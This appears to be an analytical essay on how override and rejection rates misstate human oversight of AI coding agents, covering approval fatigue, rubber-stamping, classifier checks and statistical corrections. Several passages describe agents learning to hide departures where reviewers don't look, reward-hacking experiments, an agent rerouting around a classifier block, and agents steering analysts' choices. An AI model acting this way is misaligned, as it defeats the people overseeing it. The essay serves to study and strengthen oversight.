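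An allow-rule can greatly increase an agent's realized discretion while barely changing the rejection rate. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 commands, 40 of them departures. The user sees all of them and rejects 30 of the departures and nothing else. The rejection rate is 3% and the standing rate is 25%, since 10 of the 40 departures go through. The user then allows all Python commands, which removes 600 prompts, including those for 20 of the departures. If the user is as careful as before, they will reject 15 of the 20 departures they still see. The rejection rate is now 15 out of 400, or 3.75%, so the user looks slightly stricter. But 25 of the 40 departures now go through, which raises the standing rate to 62.5%.

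An analyst can avoid this mistake by logging the commands that ran without a prompt and including them in the total. Dividing the 15 rejections by all 1,000 commands gives 1.5%, half the earlier rate. This reduces the error but may not fully correct it.

### What the new default did to the record

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. In this mode, a classifier checks actions and the user sees few prompts. Anthropic did not change the setting for users who had chosen their own default, and at first kept auto mode optional for large organisations and API customers. An update dated 22 October announced the same default for most Claude apps.

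Human rejections recorded before such a change can't be compared directly with those recorded after it. A team might once have seen 1,000 prompts a month and rejected 30. After the switch it sees 40, mostly in sessions where the classifier has repeatedly blocked the agent, and rejects 8. The number of rejections has fallen by almost three-quarters, while the rejection rate has risen from 3% to 20%. The new setting alone could produce both changes, with the same agent and the same people, but an analyst could report the fall as growing trust in the agent or the rise as growing distrust.

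Some rejections disappear because the classifier now blocks commands that a person would have refused. These blocks are not overrides, so an analyst should count them separately. Other rejections disappear because the classifier allows something that the user would have stopped. The number of human rejections is the same in both cases, so to find the second kind, the analyst would need to show people a sample of what the classifier allowed.

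For some users, auto mode adds a check. It sets aside allow-rules broad enough to run arbitrary code, such as those for Python, so the classifier examines commands that used to run without review. People still review none of these commands, but the agent is granted less discretion than before.

The people who still see ordinary prompts have also changed, because they include users who chose manual approval and may be more careful than average. A rejection rate based only on manual sessions could therefore rise after August even if no user changed their behavior. An analyst can avoid this problem by recording the mode of every session and following the same users over time, as Stiglitz followed the same judges.

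The gradual introduction of auto mode also provides a comparison group, which Stiglitz lacked because a Supreme Court ruling binds all lower courts at once. Large organisations using Claude Code kept manual approval for some weeks after other users had moved to auto mode. If rejections of plans fell by the same amount in both groups during that time, the new default probably did not cause the fall. The comparison is imperfect because companies and individuals use the agent for different work.

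Comparisons between the two modes also have selection problems. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Among these, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for. These figures don't show which mode led to more harm overall, because Anthropic does not give the share of sessions that the system flagged in each mode. If it flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, the rates would be 0.063% and 0.072% of all sessions in each mode, and manual approval would have the slightly lower rate.

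People who stop rejecting individual commands may still overrule the agent later. Anthropic says that among its team and enterprise customers, users of auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests. These users may already have been more productive, but if auto mode does increase output, more of the agent's choices will get their first human review in a finished pull request.

### Agents that learn what people accept

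So far the agent has stayed the same while its reviewers or settings changed. But an AI agent that can find out what people reject may adjust its choices accordingly, as a regulator might if it knew its minister's limit.

The simplest way for an agent to avoid a possible rejection is to ask the user to decide. For example, it can ask whether to keep an old database table instead of proposing to delete it. This is obedient as long as the question is fair. If the agent asks whether to delete the table now or after the tests, a user who would have kept it may pick one of those options without noticing that keeping it wasn't offered.

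An agent may also keep notes about a user's preferences, or its developer may train it on records of which proposals people accepted. If users keep rejecting new software libraries, for example, the agent may learn to work with the ones already installed. Its rejection rate then falls because it departs less often from what its principals want. The sessions that Kim, Wu and Kim replayed with simulated users give some support for this.

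Training on acceptance is riskier, because people accept some departures they fail to notice. The log contains the same approval for these as for good work, so training will reinforce both. An agent might learn to install fewer libraries, or it might learn to install them inside a long script where users don't look. It could learn the second habit without any intention to deceive, simply because that habit also led to approvals.

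In the following example, people review everything and never reject acceptable work, so the rejection rate is simply p × s.

| Agent | Departure rate (p) | Catch rate (s) | Rejection rate | Standing rate | Departures accepted per 1,000 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 50% | 10% | 50% | 100 |
| Learned what users want | 6% | 50% | 3% | 50% | 30 |
| Learned what users overlook | 20% | 15% | 3% | 85% | 170 |

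Training has cut both agents' rejection rates from 10% to 3%. The agent that learned what users want makes fewer departures, but half of them could still escape rejection, so its realized discretion has not changed. The agent that learned what users overlook now has much more discretion, and its users accept more bad work.

Researchers have seen the second kind of learning in experiments. In 2017 a team from OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot hand on people's judgements of short video clips. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that training language models on human approval made their answers more convincing to evaluators with limited time, but no more likely to be correct. Neither experiment measures how often this happens with commercial coding agents, whose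 users can test the code by running it.

The same question arises when the reviewer is a program. In one case that Anthropic describes, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public website instead. A classifier blocked this, and the user decided what to do next. More often, Claude looks for another route by itself after a block. That route may be safer or may have the same effect in a form the classifier doesn't recognise. In tests by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, the classifier missed 12% of artificial attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so these figures are not estimates of what the classifier misses in ordinary use.

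Later reversals can help distinguish an agent that learned what users want from one that learned what they overlook. If users eventually discover half of the departures they accepted, they will undo 15 changes per 1,000 proposals by the first agent in the table and 85 by the second, compared with 50 before training. A fall in rejections together with a rise in later reversals is therefore a warning sign. This check works only for departures that people can discover afterwards, and an agent also trained on reversals could learn to avoid being reversed.

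## How rubber-stamping empties approvals of meaning

Some users approve proposals without examining them, and so overlook nearly everything. A log does not record whether anyone examined a proposal, so an analyst needs a definition of rubber-stamping that they can test with data. A reviewer is rubber-stamping if they approve bad proposals about as often as good ones. The catch rate (s) is then barely higher than the false rejection rate (f), which is the share of reviewed acceptable decisions that the reviewer rejects.

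The two users described earlier both approved 97% of proposals, but they differ on this test. Suppose each reviews 1,000 proposals, and the second user's agent is much less reliable.

| | Careful reviewer, reliable agent | Reflexive reviewer, unreliable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Departures proposed | 10 | 100 |
| Departures rejected | 9 (90%) | 3 (3%) |
| Acceptable proposals rejected | 21 (2.1%) | 27 (3%) |
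| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Departures among the 970 approved | 1 (0.1%) | 97 (10%) |

The first reviewer's agreement with the agent is justified, and their approval is informative because it lowers the share of departures from 1% to 0.1%. The second reviewer's approval is uninformative because departures make up 10% of proposals both before review and among those approved.

People can do much better than the second reviewer. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant that handled e-mail, travel and purchases. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task, such as reading the user's bank transactions. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action approved 94.1% of those the task required and 40.3% of those that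 went beyond it. Their catch rate was about 60% and their false rejection rate about 6%.

These participants might look like rubber-stampers in an ordinary log. If only 1% of the actions had gone beyond the task, and the participants had reviewed them equally well, they would have approved 93.6% of all prompts, close to the 93% that Anthropic reported for Claude Code users in March 2026.

### A dangerous command in each of 1,053 sessions

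Telling the two kinds of reviewer apart requires knowing which proposals were bad. In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers, recruited through a research vendor, worked with a coding agent in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text had changed, so approving it did no harm.

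Only 143 testers (13.6%; 95% confidence interval about 11.5% to 15.7%) rejected the command. About 86% of these departures would have passed review, even though every one reached a person. Testers rejected about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic also ran the same commands through auto mode's classifier, which blocked 937 (89%), and its block rate did not decline over the session.

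The published counts are enough to reconstruct how often the testers and the classifier agreed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Testers caught about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but 5% of those it missed. If the testers and the classifier had both checked every command, together they would have stopped 943, six more than the classifier alone. Adding a tired reviewer to an automatic check may therefore help very little, particularly if both tend to miss the same commands.

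The testers had little to lose by approving a risky command in somebody else's test environment, so doing so was less foolish than it would be on a company's live database. But people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual. The experiment can't show which effect was larger. Even if developers caught three times as many risky commands in their own work, 59% would still get through.

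Anthropic did not report how often the testers refused ordinary commands, so we can't tell whether they were rubber-stamping. If they refused about 3%, as Claude Code users do, they were roughly four times as likely to reject a dangerous command as an ordinary one, but less than twice as likely after 50 prompts. By then, their approval would have barely depended on whether the command was dangerous.

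Fatigue may explain only part of the decline over the session. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people, and Anthropic does not explain how the vendor chose when to show it. Someone who clicks quickly may reach the fiftieth prompt while a slower reader is still on the twentieth, so part of the decline could come from differences between the testers.

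The experiment tested only one kind of departure, a dangerous command, so its 13.6% catch rate is not a general measure of human review. The developers Wu and colleagues surveyed most often stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task, and reviewers may be better or worse at noticing misunderstandings.

Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it published the experiment in the post announcing that auto mode would replace manual approval as the default. It had designed both the prompts that the testers failed to read and the classifier that did better. Anthropic had reported less favorable results for the classifier in March, when auto mode missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, while blocking only 0.4% of ordinary actions. It warned then that auto mode could not simply replace careful human review when the stakes were high.

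Simon Willison, a programmer who often writes about the security of AI agents, agreed in a post the day after the announcement that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constant approvals. But he pointed out that auto mode would still have allowed 11% of the dangerous commands. He wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims, especially about hostile instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

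### What practitioners say about their own approvals

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked people who use agents at work how they decide on permission requests. They interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 others to see whether the same habits were common. They asked the survey's permission questions of the 107 respondents who had noticed such requests or were unsure whether they had. Respondents could choose several answers.

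| How respondents handle permission requests | Share |
|---|---|
| Read them carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Check which file the request names | 31.8% |
| Look mainly at the command or title | 25.2% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |

A third also said they had become less careful over time. But 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely than others. If that is accurate, these people are not rubber-stamping everything, because they save their attention for the requests that could do the most harm.

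These answers are hard to reconcile with the catch rate in Anthropic's experiment. If nearly half of the testers had read every prompt carefully and understood it, they should have caught far more than 13.6% of plainly dangerous commands. The two groups may differ, since Salerno and colleagues recruited through professional contacts, Reddit and social media, and probably attracted people with strong views about permissions. People may also overestimate how carefully they read, or read a command in full without realising what it will do.

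Developers who review an agent's code carefully do not seem to review its other actions more carefully. Wu and colleagues also asked developers how often they approve seven kinds of agent action without close review, including running privileged commands and reading secret files. Among those who carefully review most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approve at least one of these kinds without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A team therefore can't assume that developers who are strict about code are also strict about commands.

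Of the developers who knew about security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who did not. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which they needed to do because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more prompts. The survey did not record what the agents proposed, so it cannot show how many of these approvals were mistakes.

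### Why people stop reading

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering too many approval requests. If a developer needs 15 seconds to understand a command, 300 prompts take an hour and a quarter. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited, and compares a safeguard that requests approval five times with one that requests it hundreds of times. The second gives the reviewer more decisions to make, but they may be clicking by reflex when the harmful one arrives. People also have to read more than commands. According to Inc. Russia, a business news site, Anthropic estimated that even its non-technical staff would need half their working day to read everything their agents produce.

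Many prompts are also hard to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in commercial products show only a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that a user who sees a command to run a Python setup script cannot tell what the script contains. That paper examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and traced 105 of them partly to user review. In 80 of these, the user had allowed actions without a prompt; in 31, the prompt had not shown what the command would do to the files; and a few involved both. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) adds that the information needed to judge an action may lie elsewhere, such as in what the agent did several steps earlier.

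Fewer prompts do not guarantee more careful answers, however. In Yan's experiment, another 35 participants first set a rule for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. Each rule let the assistant go ahead, made it ask, or blocked the action. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. They then saw about 11 prompts each instead of 18, yet approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions that reached them. Even counting the actions their rules blocked, they stopped only 40% of the overreach, while people who had to answer every prompt stopped 60%. Yan's sessions were short, so this is poor evidence about what happens after hundreds of prompts.

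Deadlines make people less careful no matter how many prompts they get. Salerno and colleagues interviewed one practitioner who described having three hours to deliver a piece of work, reading nothing, and shipping it once it passed a test. Another often approved requests without much thought when in a hurry. A catch rate measured in a quiet week may therefore overstate how much reviewers catch in the week before a release.

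Bad proposals may also be so rare that reading seems pointless. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is a departure that would take an hour to repair. Reading every prompt saves at most 3.6 seconds per prompt on average, less than the 15 seconds it takes. If the departure would instead destroy a full day's work, reading saves up to 29 seconds per prompt and is worthwhile. Approving routine commands without reading them can therefore be sensible, but the habit becomes harmful when a consequential command looks like all the others.

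People also miss rare things even when they are trying to find them, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. When half of the images contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% contained one, they missed 30%. They also gave up sooner, as if they had learned that there was usually nothing to find.

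Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff objected in 2007 that many of these misses were slips of the hand. People had got used to pressing the "nothing there" key, and made far fewer errors when they could correct their last answer. Later experiments with simulated airport baggage still found the effect when people could correct themselves, so these slips do not seem to explain all of it. Both explanations could apply to permission prompts, since a developer who has approved 60 commands may overlook the danger in the next one, or notice it just after clicking.

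This may help explain why Yan's participants did so much better than Anthropic's testers. Overreach made up 39% of the actions in Yan's experiment, while Anthropic's testers saw one planted command among possibly dozens of ordinary ones. The experiments differ in too many other ways for us to tell how much of the gap comes from rarity.

Trust in the system makes rubber-stamping worse. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a computer's advice, or to miss what it fails to point out, when other information should have led to a different decision. In a simulated flight task that Linda Skitka and colleagues reported in 1999, people without a computer aid responded to 97% of certain events. People whose aid failed to announce those events responded to only 59%, although their instruments showed them. A Drexel University professor cited by Inc. Russia says an AI system can perform well for months,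 so employees learn that checking rarely changes anything, and they are then expected to step in when it fails.

In an Anthropic experiment from October 2026, AI agents strongly influenced experts' choices. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that 50 analysts used Claude Code to evaluate a fictional advice programme for farms. They made four choices of method, each between two reasonable options. The researchers had told each agent to argue for one option, picked at random, without distorting the data. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with about 50% expected without any influence. Those who had first preferred the other option changed their minds in 60% of cases.

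TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* objects that following a sound argument for a defensible method is not the same as giving up one's own judgement. This is fair, and the experiment does not measure a catch rate, since neither option was a departure. But the agent's preference was random, so much of the agreement must have come from its advocacy. If an analyst's approval depends mainly on which option the agent recommended, a high approval rate is weak evidence that the analyst would have chosen the same option alone.

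### Officials who rarely depart from a score

Governments faced this problem before coding agents existed, when they gave officials computer-generated scores and left the final decision to them. In Catalonia, prison staff use RisCanvi to estimate whether an inmate will reoffend. Spanish police use VioGén to estimate the risk of further violence against a woman who has reported a partner. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get.

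| System | Who could depart from the result | Published rate of departure |
|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi, Catalonia | Prison professionals | About 3% |
| VioGén, Spain | Police officers | About 5% |
| Profiling of the unemployed, Poland | Job centre clerks | 0.58% |

The newspaper *La Vanguardia* published the RisCanvi figure in 2021. The VioGén figure comes from a 2022 audit by Eticas, a Spanish organisation that examines algorithms. The Polish figure comes from a 2015 report by the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* also reports that professionals' assessments seem to match the algorithm's in the great majority of cases, although the professionals are free to disagree.

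Of the three, Poland has the best evidence that little review took place. Accounts of the system mention clerks who had too little time to consider the result, feared trouble with their supervisors if they changed it, or believed the computer was objective. None of the three rates measures how long officials spent on a case, so the time pressure in Poland is known from people's reports rather than from measurement.

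The Spanish cases also show that override counts depend on which changes officials are allowed to make. VioGén's rules let officers raise a risk level but not lower it, so no override would be recorded when an officer thought a score was too high. Scores that are too low are more dangerous. Euronews (2024) describes a woman whose husband murdered her after VioGén had rated her "low risk". One such case cannot show how often officers accept scores that are too low. To measure that, someone would have to collect cases that were scored too low and count how often officers raised the score.

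A low override rate can also hide a good deal of human judgement, because officials in all three systems entered much of the information from which the computer calculated its result. A police officer who thinks a woman is in great danger may answer VioGén's questions accordingly and then have no reason to change the score. In Poland, a clerk who disliked a profile could in principle have changed an answer instead of overriding the result.

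Professionals may have good reason to agree with RisCanvi. Castillo Ocaranza, a computer scientist who has studied the tool, reports that it is about as accurate as human experts but tends to be more lenient. If professionals would be stricter on their own, we would expect them to raise its scores fairly often, yet they depart from them only 3% of the time. They may have found the scores persuasive or just easier to leave alone.

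### Doctors who dismiss nearly every warning

A reviewer can also reject by reflex. When a doctor enters a prescription, the hospital's software may warn that the drug interacts with another one or that the patient is allergic to it. The doctor can change the prescription or overrule the software by dismissing the warning. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians dismissed between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts.

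These rates are weak evidence of close supervision, because dismissals often depend little on the danger. Thomas Isaac and colleagues studied the electronic prescriptions of 2,872 American clinicians in 2009. The clinicians accepted 10.4% of the alerts for the most serious drug interactions and 7.1% of those for the least serious. If they had weighed each warning, the gap should have been much larger, unless the software's severity ratings were poor.

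Karen Nanji and colleagues (2014) also judged whether a sample of dismissals was appropriate. Clinicians dismissed 77% of allergy alerts and 78% of alerts advising a different drug or dose because of a patient's kidney function. But 92% of the allergy dismissals were appropriate, compared with 12% of the kidney dismissals. Clinicians had therefore wrongly dismissed about 6% of all allergy alerts and 69% of all kidney alerts, even though the override rates were nearly identical.

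The same would be true of a developer who has lost patience with a coding agent and rejects nine in ten of its proposals without reading them. If s and f are both 90%, a rejection gives no information about the proposal. The agent has little realized discretion, because only 10% of its departures survive. But this isn't a result of the developer's judgement, and the team also loses 90% of the agent's good work.

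### Signs of rubber-stamping in a log

An analyst who has only a log can look for signs that people approve requests without reading them. The most direct sign is decision time, the interval between a prompt's appearance and the user's answer. Nobody can read and understand a 60-word command in half a second, so a long run of such approvals is good evidence that the user did not examine them. Quick approvals of short, familiar commands are weaker evidence, because an experienced developer can recognise the command that runs the project's tests at a glance, and may already know what the agent will ask from watching it work. A long interval does not prove care either, since the user may have stepped away.

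Average approval times can mislead. Suppose 95% of prompts are routine. One developer approves these in one second but spends 20 seconds on each of the others, while a colleague spends two seconds on every prompt. The first developer has the lower median time but is probably the better reviewer. An analyst should therefore compare each person's times for short and long commands, and for routine and consequential ones. A user who takes as long over a request to delete a database as over a request to list files has probably stopped distinguishing between them.

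Approval rates that do not vary with risk are a related sign of rubber-stamping, but a risky action is not necessarily a bad one. An agent may be especially careful before it deletes anything, so a good reviewer would approve most deletions. Rates that do vary with risk can also mislead, because a user who refuses every command containing the word "delete" will reject risky commands more often but may not have read any of them to the end.

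*It Is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes a company's security team that used an AI companion to draft reports on possible attacks. When the companion judged an alert harmless, its report contained no recommendation, so the fact that analysts never struck one out does not show uncritical trust. When the companion called an alert uncertain, analysts made up their own minds and closed 26 of 40 such alerts as harmless. Analysts reused most of the companion's text whether they kept its recommendation (a median of 97.2%) or removed it (94.2%), so measuring only copied text would have missed the disagreement.

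A user's rejection rate may fall during a session because the user is getting tired, or because the agent departs less often from what the user wants once the user has corrected its early misunderstandings. In Anthropic's experiment, improvement in the agent could not have caused the fall from 17% to 5%, because Anthropic supplied the dangerous command itself.

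## Working back from an override rate to realized discretion

Signs in a log can suggest that people are rubber-stamping, but they don't give the probability that a departure survives review. An override rate mixes what the agent proposed with how reviewers responded, so an analyst has to separate the two to estimate that probability.

### What goes into the rate

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions and 100 of them are departures, so the departure rate (p) is 10%. People review 800 of the decisions (r = 80%), picked without regard to quality, and so see 80 departures and 720 acceptable decisions. Of these, they reject 40 departures (s = 50%) and 18 acceptable decisions (f = 2.5%). The log therefore contains 58 overrides, or 5.8% of all decisions.

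In general, the override rate over all decisions (R) is

R = r × [p × s + (1 − p) × f].

Inside the brackets, p × s is the share of reviewed decisions that reviewers rightly reject, and (1 − p) × f is the share they reject even though the principal would have accepted them. Multiplying by r turns these into shares of all decisions.

Only p describes the agent's conduct. Coverage and the catch rate describe the strength of control, and f describes how often reviewers reject good work. The standing rate, 1 − r × s, depends on neither p nor f. In the example it is 60%, since 60 of the 100 departures stand. If a new version of the agent made half as many departures, the override rate would fall to 3.9%, but the standing rate would still be 60%.

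If reviewers see departures more often than acceptable decisions, or the reverse, the analyst needs a separate coverage figure for each, as with the benefits office and its tribunal.

People may also undo a departure later. If they eventually roll back a share v of the departures that survived review, the share still standing is

(1 − r × s) × (1 − v).

If users find and undo 15 of the 60 survivors, v is 25% and the share still standing falls to 45%. A project would report a revert rate of only 1.6%, because it would divide those 15 by all 942 decisions that nobody had overridden. To calculate v, somebody must also find the 45 departures that nobody undid.

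### Three routes to 3%

Very different arrangements can produce the same override rate. In the table, people review every decision, so r is 100%.

| Reviewers | p | s | f | Override rate | Standing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch everything and never reject good work | 3% | 100% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Catch as little as Anthropic's 1,053 testers, but never reject good work | 22% | 13.6% | 0% | 3% | 86% |
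| Reject 3% of proposals at random | any | 3% | 3% | 3% | 97% |

Collecting more of the same data does not help. A log of a million prompts would establish the 3% very precisely, but every row of the table would still fit it equally well. Statisticians would say that realized discretion is not identified, because even an exact value of r leaves one equation with three unknowns.

The log still limits the possible values of the standing rate if reviewers reject departures at least as often as they reject acceptable proposals. The rejection rate among reviewed decisions, R/r, is an average of s and f, so s must be at least R/r. The standing rate then lies between 1 − r and 1 − R. With full coverage and an override rate of 3%, the range is 0% to 97%. With 40% coverage and an override rate of 1.2%, it is 60% to 98.8%. Low coverage alone therefore implies a high standing rate, because even perfect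 reviewers can't stop departures they never see.

Trends in the override rate can be equally uninformative when departures are rare. Suppose 1% of proposals are departures, and reviewers catch 60% of them but also reject 2.4% of acceptable proposals. The override rate is 3.0%, and four-fifths of the rejected proposals are acceptable. If the reviewers then get tired and catch only 30% of departures, the override rate falls to 2.7%. A team tracking that rate would hardly notice the change, though the share of departures left standing would have risen from 40% to 70%.

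### Correcting for an imperfect reviewer

Epidemiologists have a similar problem when they estimate how common a disease is from a test that makes mistakes. The test misses some sick people and gives some healthy people a positive result. In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for this, which, as *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) explains, comes from rearranging the equation for the share of positive results. One can treat a reviewer as the test and a rejection as a positive result. The catch rate is then what doctors call sensitivity, and 1 − f is what they call specificity. Solving the equation for the departure rate gives

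p = (R/r − f) / (s − f).

Suppose people review everything and reject 3% of it, and their catch rate is 13.6%.

| False rejection rate (f) | Estimated departure rate (p) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 22% |
| 1% | 16% |
| 2% | 8.6% |
| 3% | 0% |

The same log and catch rate are consistent with an agent that departs from its principal's wishes in more than a fifth of its decisions and with one that never does. When f is near 2%, an error of one percentage point in f changes the estimate of p by about eight points, while an error of one point in s changes it by less than one. The standing rate is 86% in every row, so an analyst who wants to know only the agent's realized discretion can concentrate on r and s, but judging the agent's conduct also requires a very good estimate of f.

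*Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence* (2020) describes an early survey of COVID-19 antibodies that ran into this difficulty. The survey had 50 positive results, but the researchers had at first checked the test on only 371 samples known to be negative, three of which came out positive. With so little evidence about false positives, nearly all of the confidence intervals they calculated for the share of people infected included zero. The team then gathered results from 2,953 more negative samples. An analyst working with a 3% override rate is in much the same position as the team was before it had those extra samples if the only evidence about f is a few dozen second opinions.

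If f is above the rejection rate, the formula gives a negative departure rate, which is meaningless (*A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability*, 2024). This may happen by chance, or because f was measured on different people or a different kind of work. The formula also fails when reviewers are rubber-stamping, because s − f is then close to zero and a small error in either figure produces a large error in p.

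The correction also doesn't help when the override rate is zero. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand and an automatic check on its conversations. In one batch of 100 test conversations, the check failed none of them, while human review confirmed 23 distinct defects. With no rejections, R is zero, and the formula never gives a departure rate above zero, whatever the catch rate.

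The check had missed so much mainly because of how the company had built it. A language model had noted a suspected fault in 125 of 220 conversations, but the check responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules, so the notes had no effect. A reviewer of an agent's work might likewise notice a problem and have no suitable way to record it.

Uncertainty about s and f also makes p uncertain. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) handles this by recalculating the corrected estimate 10,000 times, each time drawing new values for the error rates and a new sample of papers. The spread of the results gives a confidence interval. This method assumes that the error rates are the same for all cases, which is false if reviewers get tired during a session. It is therefore better to apply the correction separately to early and late prompts, or to routine and consequential ones.

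The estimate of p can also be wrong if the catch rate was measured on a different kind of departure. The 13.6% comes from plainly dangerous commands, and reviewers may catch ordinary departures at a different rate. With an override rate of 3% and f at 2%, a catch rate of 13.6% gives an estimate of 8.6%. The estimate rises to 33% if reviewers catch only 5% of ordinary departures, and falls to 2.6% if they catch 40%. Zhang and colleagues had a related problem. They had measured their check's catch rate on recurring patterns of faults but wanted to correct a rate per conversation, and they presented the result only as an order of magnitude.

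### Second opinions and random audits

Each term in the formula needs its own evidence.

| Term | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage (r) | Logs of all actions, including those that ran without a prompt | Departures may reach reviewers more or less often than other actions |
| Catch rate (s) | Seeded tests | Seeds may be easier to spot than real departures |
| False rejection rate (f) | Blind second review of rejections and approvals | The second reviewers also make mistakes |
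| Departure rate (p) | Random audits, above all of decisions nobody reviewed | Auditors may disagree about what the principal wanted |

In a blind second review, other people judge a mix of rejected and approved proposals without knowing the first reviewer's decisions. They should have more time and information than the first reviewer had.

In a hypothetical case, the first reviewers reject 300 of 10,000 proposals. The second reviewers judge all 300 rejections and find 180 departures and 120 acceptable proposals. They also judge a random sample of 970 of the 9,700 approvals and find 18 departures, which suggests about 180 among all the approvals. That makes about 360 departures in total, of which the first reviewers caught about half. The first reviewers also rejected 120 of the roughly 9,640 acceptable proposals, so f is about 1.2%.

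This procedure also estimates s, using ordinary departures rather than artificial ones. The estimate is rough because it rests on a count of only 18, and sampling error alone would allow a catch rate between about 39% and 63%. The second reviewers may also overlook the same departures as the first, which would make the catch rate look too high. The estimate is still a useful check on a seeded test. If reviewers catch 85% of the seeds but only 50% of the departures that second reviewers can find, the seeds are probably too easy to catch.

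Random audits cover the decisions that nobody reviewed. In *Auditing Executive Discretion*, the law professor Cuellar (2006) proposed them for decisions by American officials, such as whose assets to freeze or which factories to inspect. Courts usually do little to review these decisions. He argued that courts tend to apply the same degree of scrutiny to every case of a given kind, which makes closer scrutiny seem too expensive. An auditor can instead examine a small random sample thoroughly and publish the results.

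The size of the sample matters much more than the share of decisions it covers. Cuellar notes that 500 to 1,000 cases can describe even a huge population fairly well. If half the decisions in a very large population have some feature, it will usually appear in 47% to 53% of a sample of 1,000. But 25 of the roughly 500 people then held at Guantanamo would be too few for firm conclusions, even though they would be 5% of the cases. If auditors checked 500 of an AI agent's unreviewed actions and found ten departures, they would estimate the departure rate at 2%, give or take about 1.2 points. If they found none, the rate would very probably be below 0.6%.

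Cuellar also discusses decisions not to act, such as leaving a charity off a list of terrorist organisations. Auditing every charity would cost too much, so he considers sampling only "near misses", the charities that officials looked at but did not list. A coding agent makes a similar decision when it comes across a security hole and doesn't mention it. No prompt or command records that choice. To find it, an auditor would have to read what the agent saw as well as what it did, perhaps starting with sessions in which a test failed or a warning appeared.

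An auditor needs access to all the relevant evidence, and Cuellar would give government auditors the power to demand documents and testimony. To audit an agent, an auditor would need a complete record of its instructions, the files it read and the results of its commands. Keeping such records costs money and may expose private data. From a sample of 400 reports by American government audit offices, Cuellar concluded that the offices at the time seldom examined random samples of individual decisions, and he expected officials to resist anyone who tried.

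### Fake weapons in real luggage

Airports have long used seeded tests on a large scale. While a security officer examines X-ray images of passengers' bags, the computer occasionally adds a prerecorded image of a gun, knife or bomb to one of them, logs whether the officer finds it, and gives the officer feedback (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*).

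The projected images also keep officers alert, because real weapons are rare. At many airports under EU rules, officers whose hit rate is too low must take extra training and pass a test before they return to screening. *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, describes a similar American system in which managers check the results every month and send anyone below a secret target for more training.

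Officers usually find 80% to 90% of the projected objects. The rate was 88% at the European airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied. They also asked 51 officers to assess a sample of 600 test images, and the officers rated 34% unrealistic. Some objects seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and others lay where no terrorist would put them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The officers rated 65% of the images unrealistic when the object was projected onto loose items in a tray, compared with 8% when it was in a bag.

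Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the hit rate probably overstates how many real weapons officers would find. Even if officers found the object in every unrealistic image, they must have found it in about 82% of the realistic ones to reach 88% overall. They would then have missed 18% of the realistic ones, compared with 12% of all images. The projected images are more reliable for comparing officers with each other, since officers who find more projected objects also do better in a separate certification test.

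In addition to using projected images, the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers, sends people through checkpoints with forbidden items. GAO reports about 6,500 of these tests a year. They cover searches of bags and passengers as well as the reading of images.

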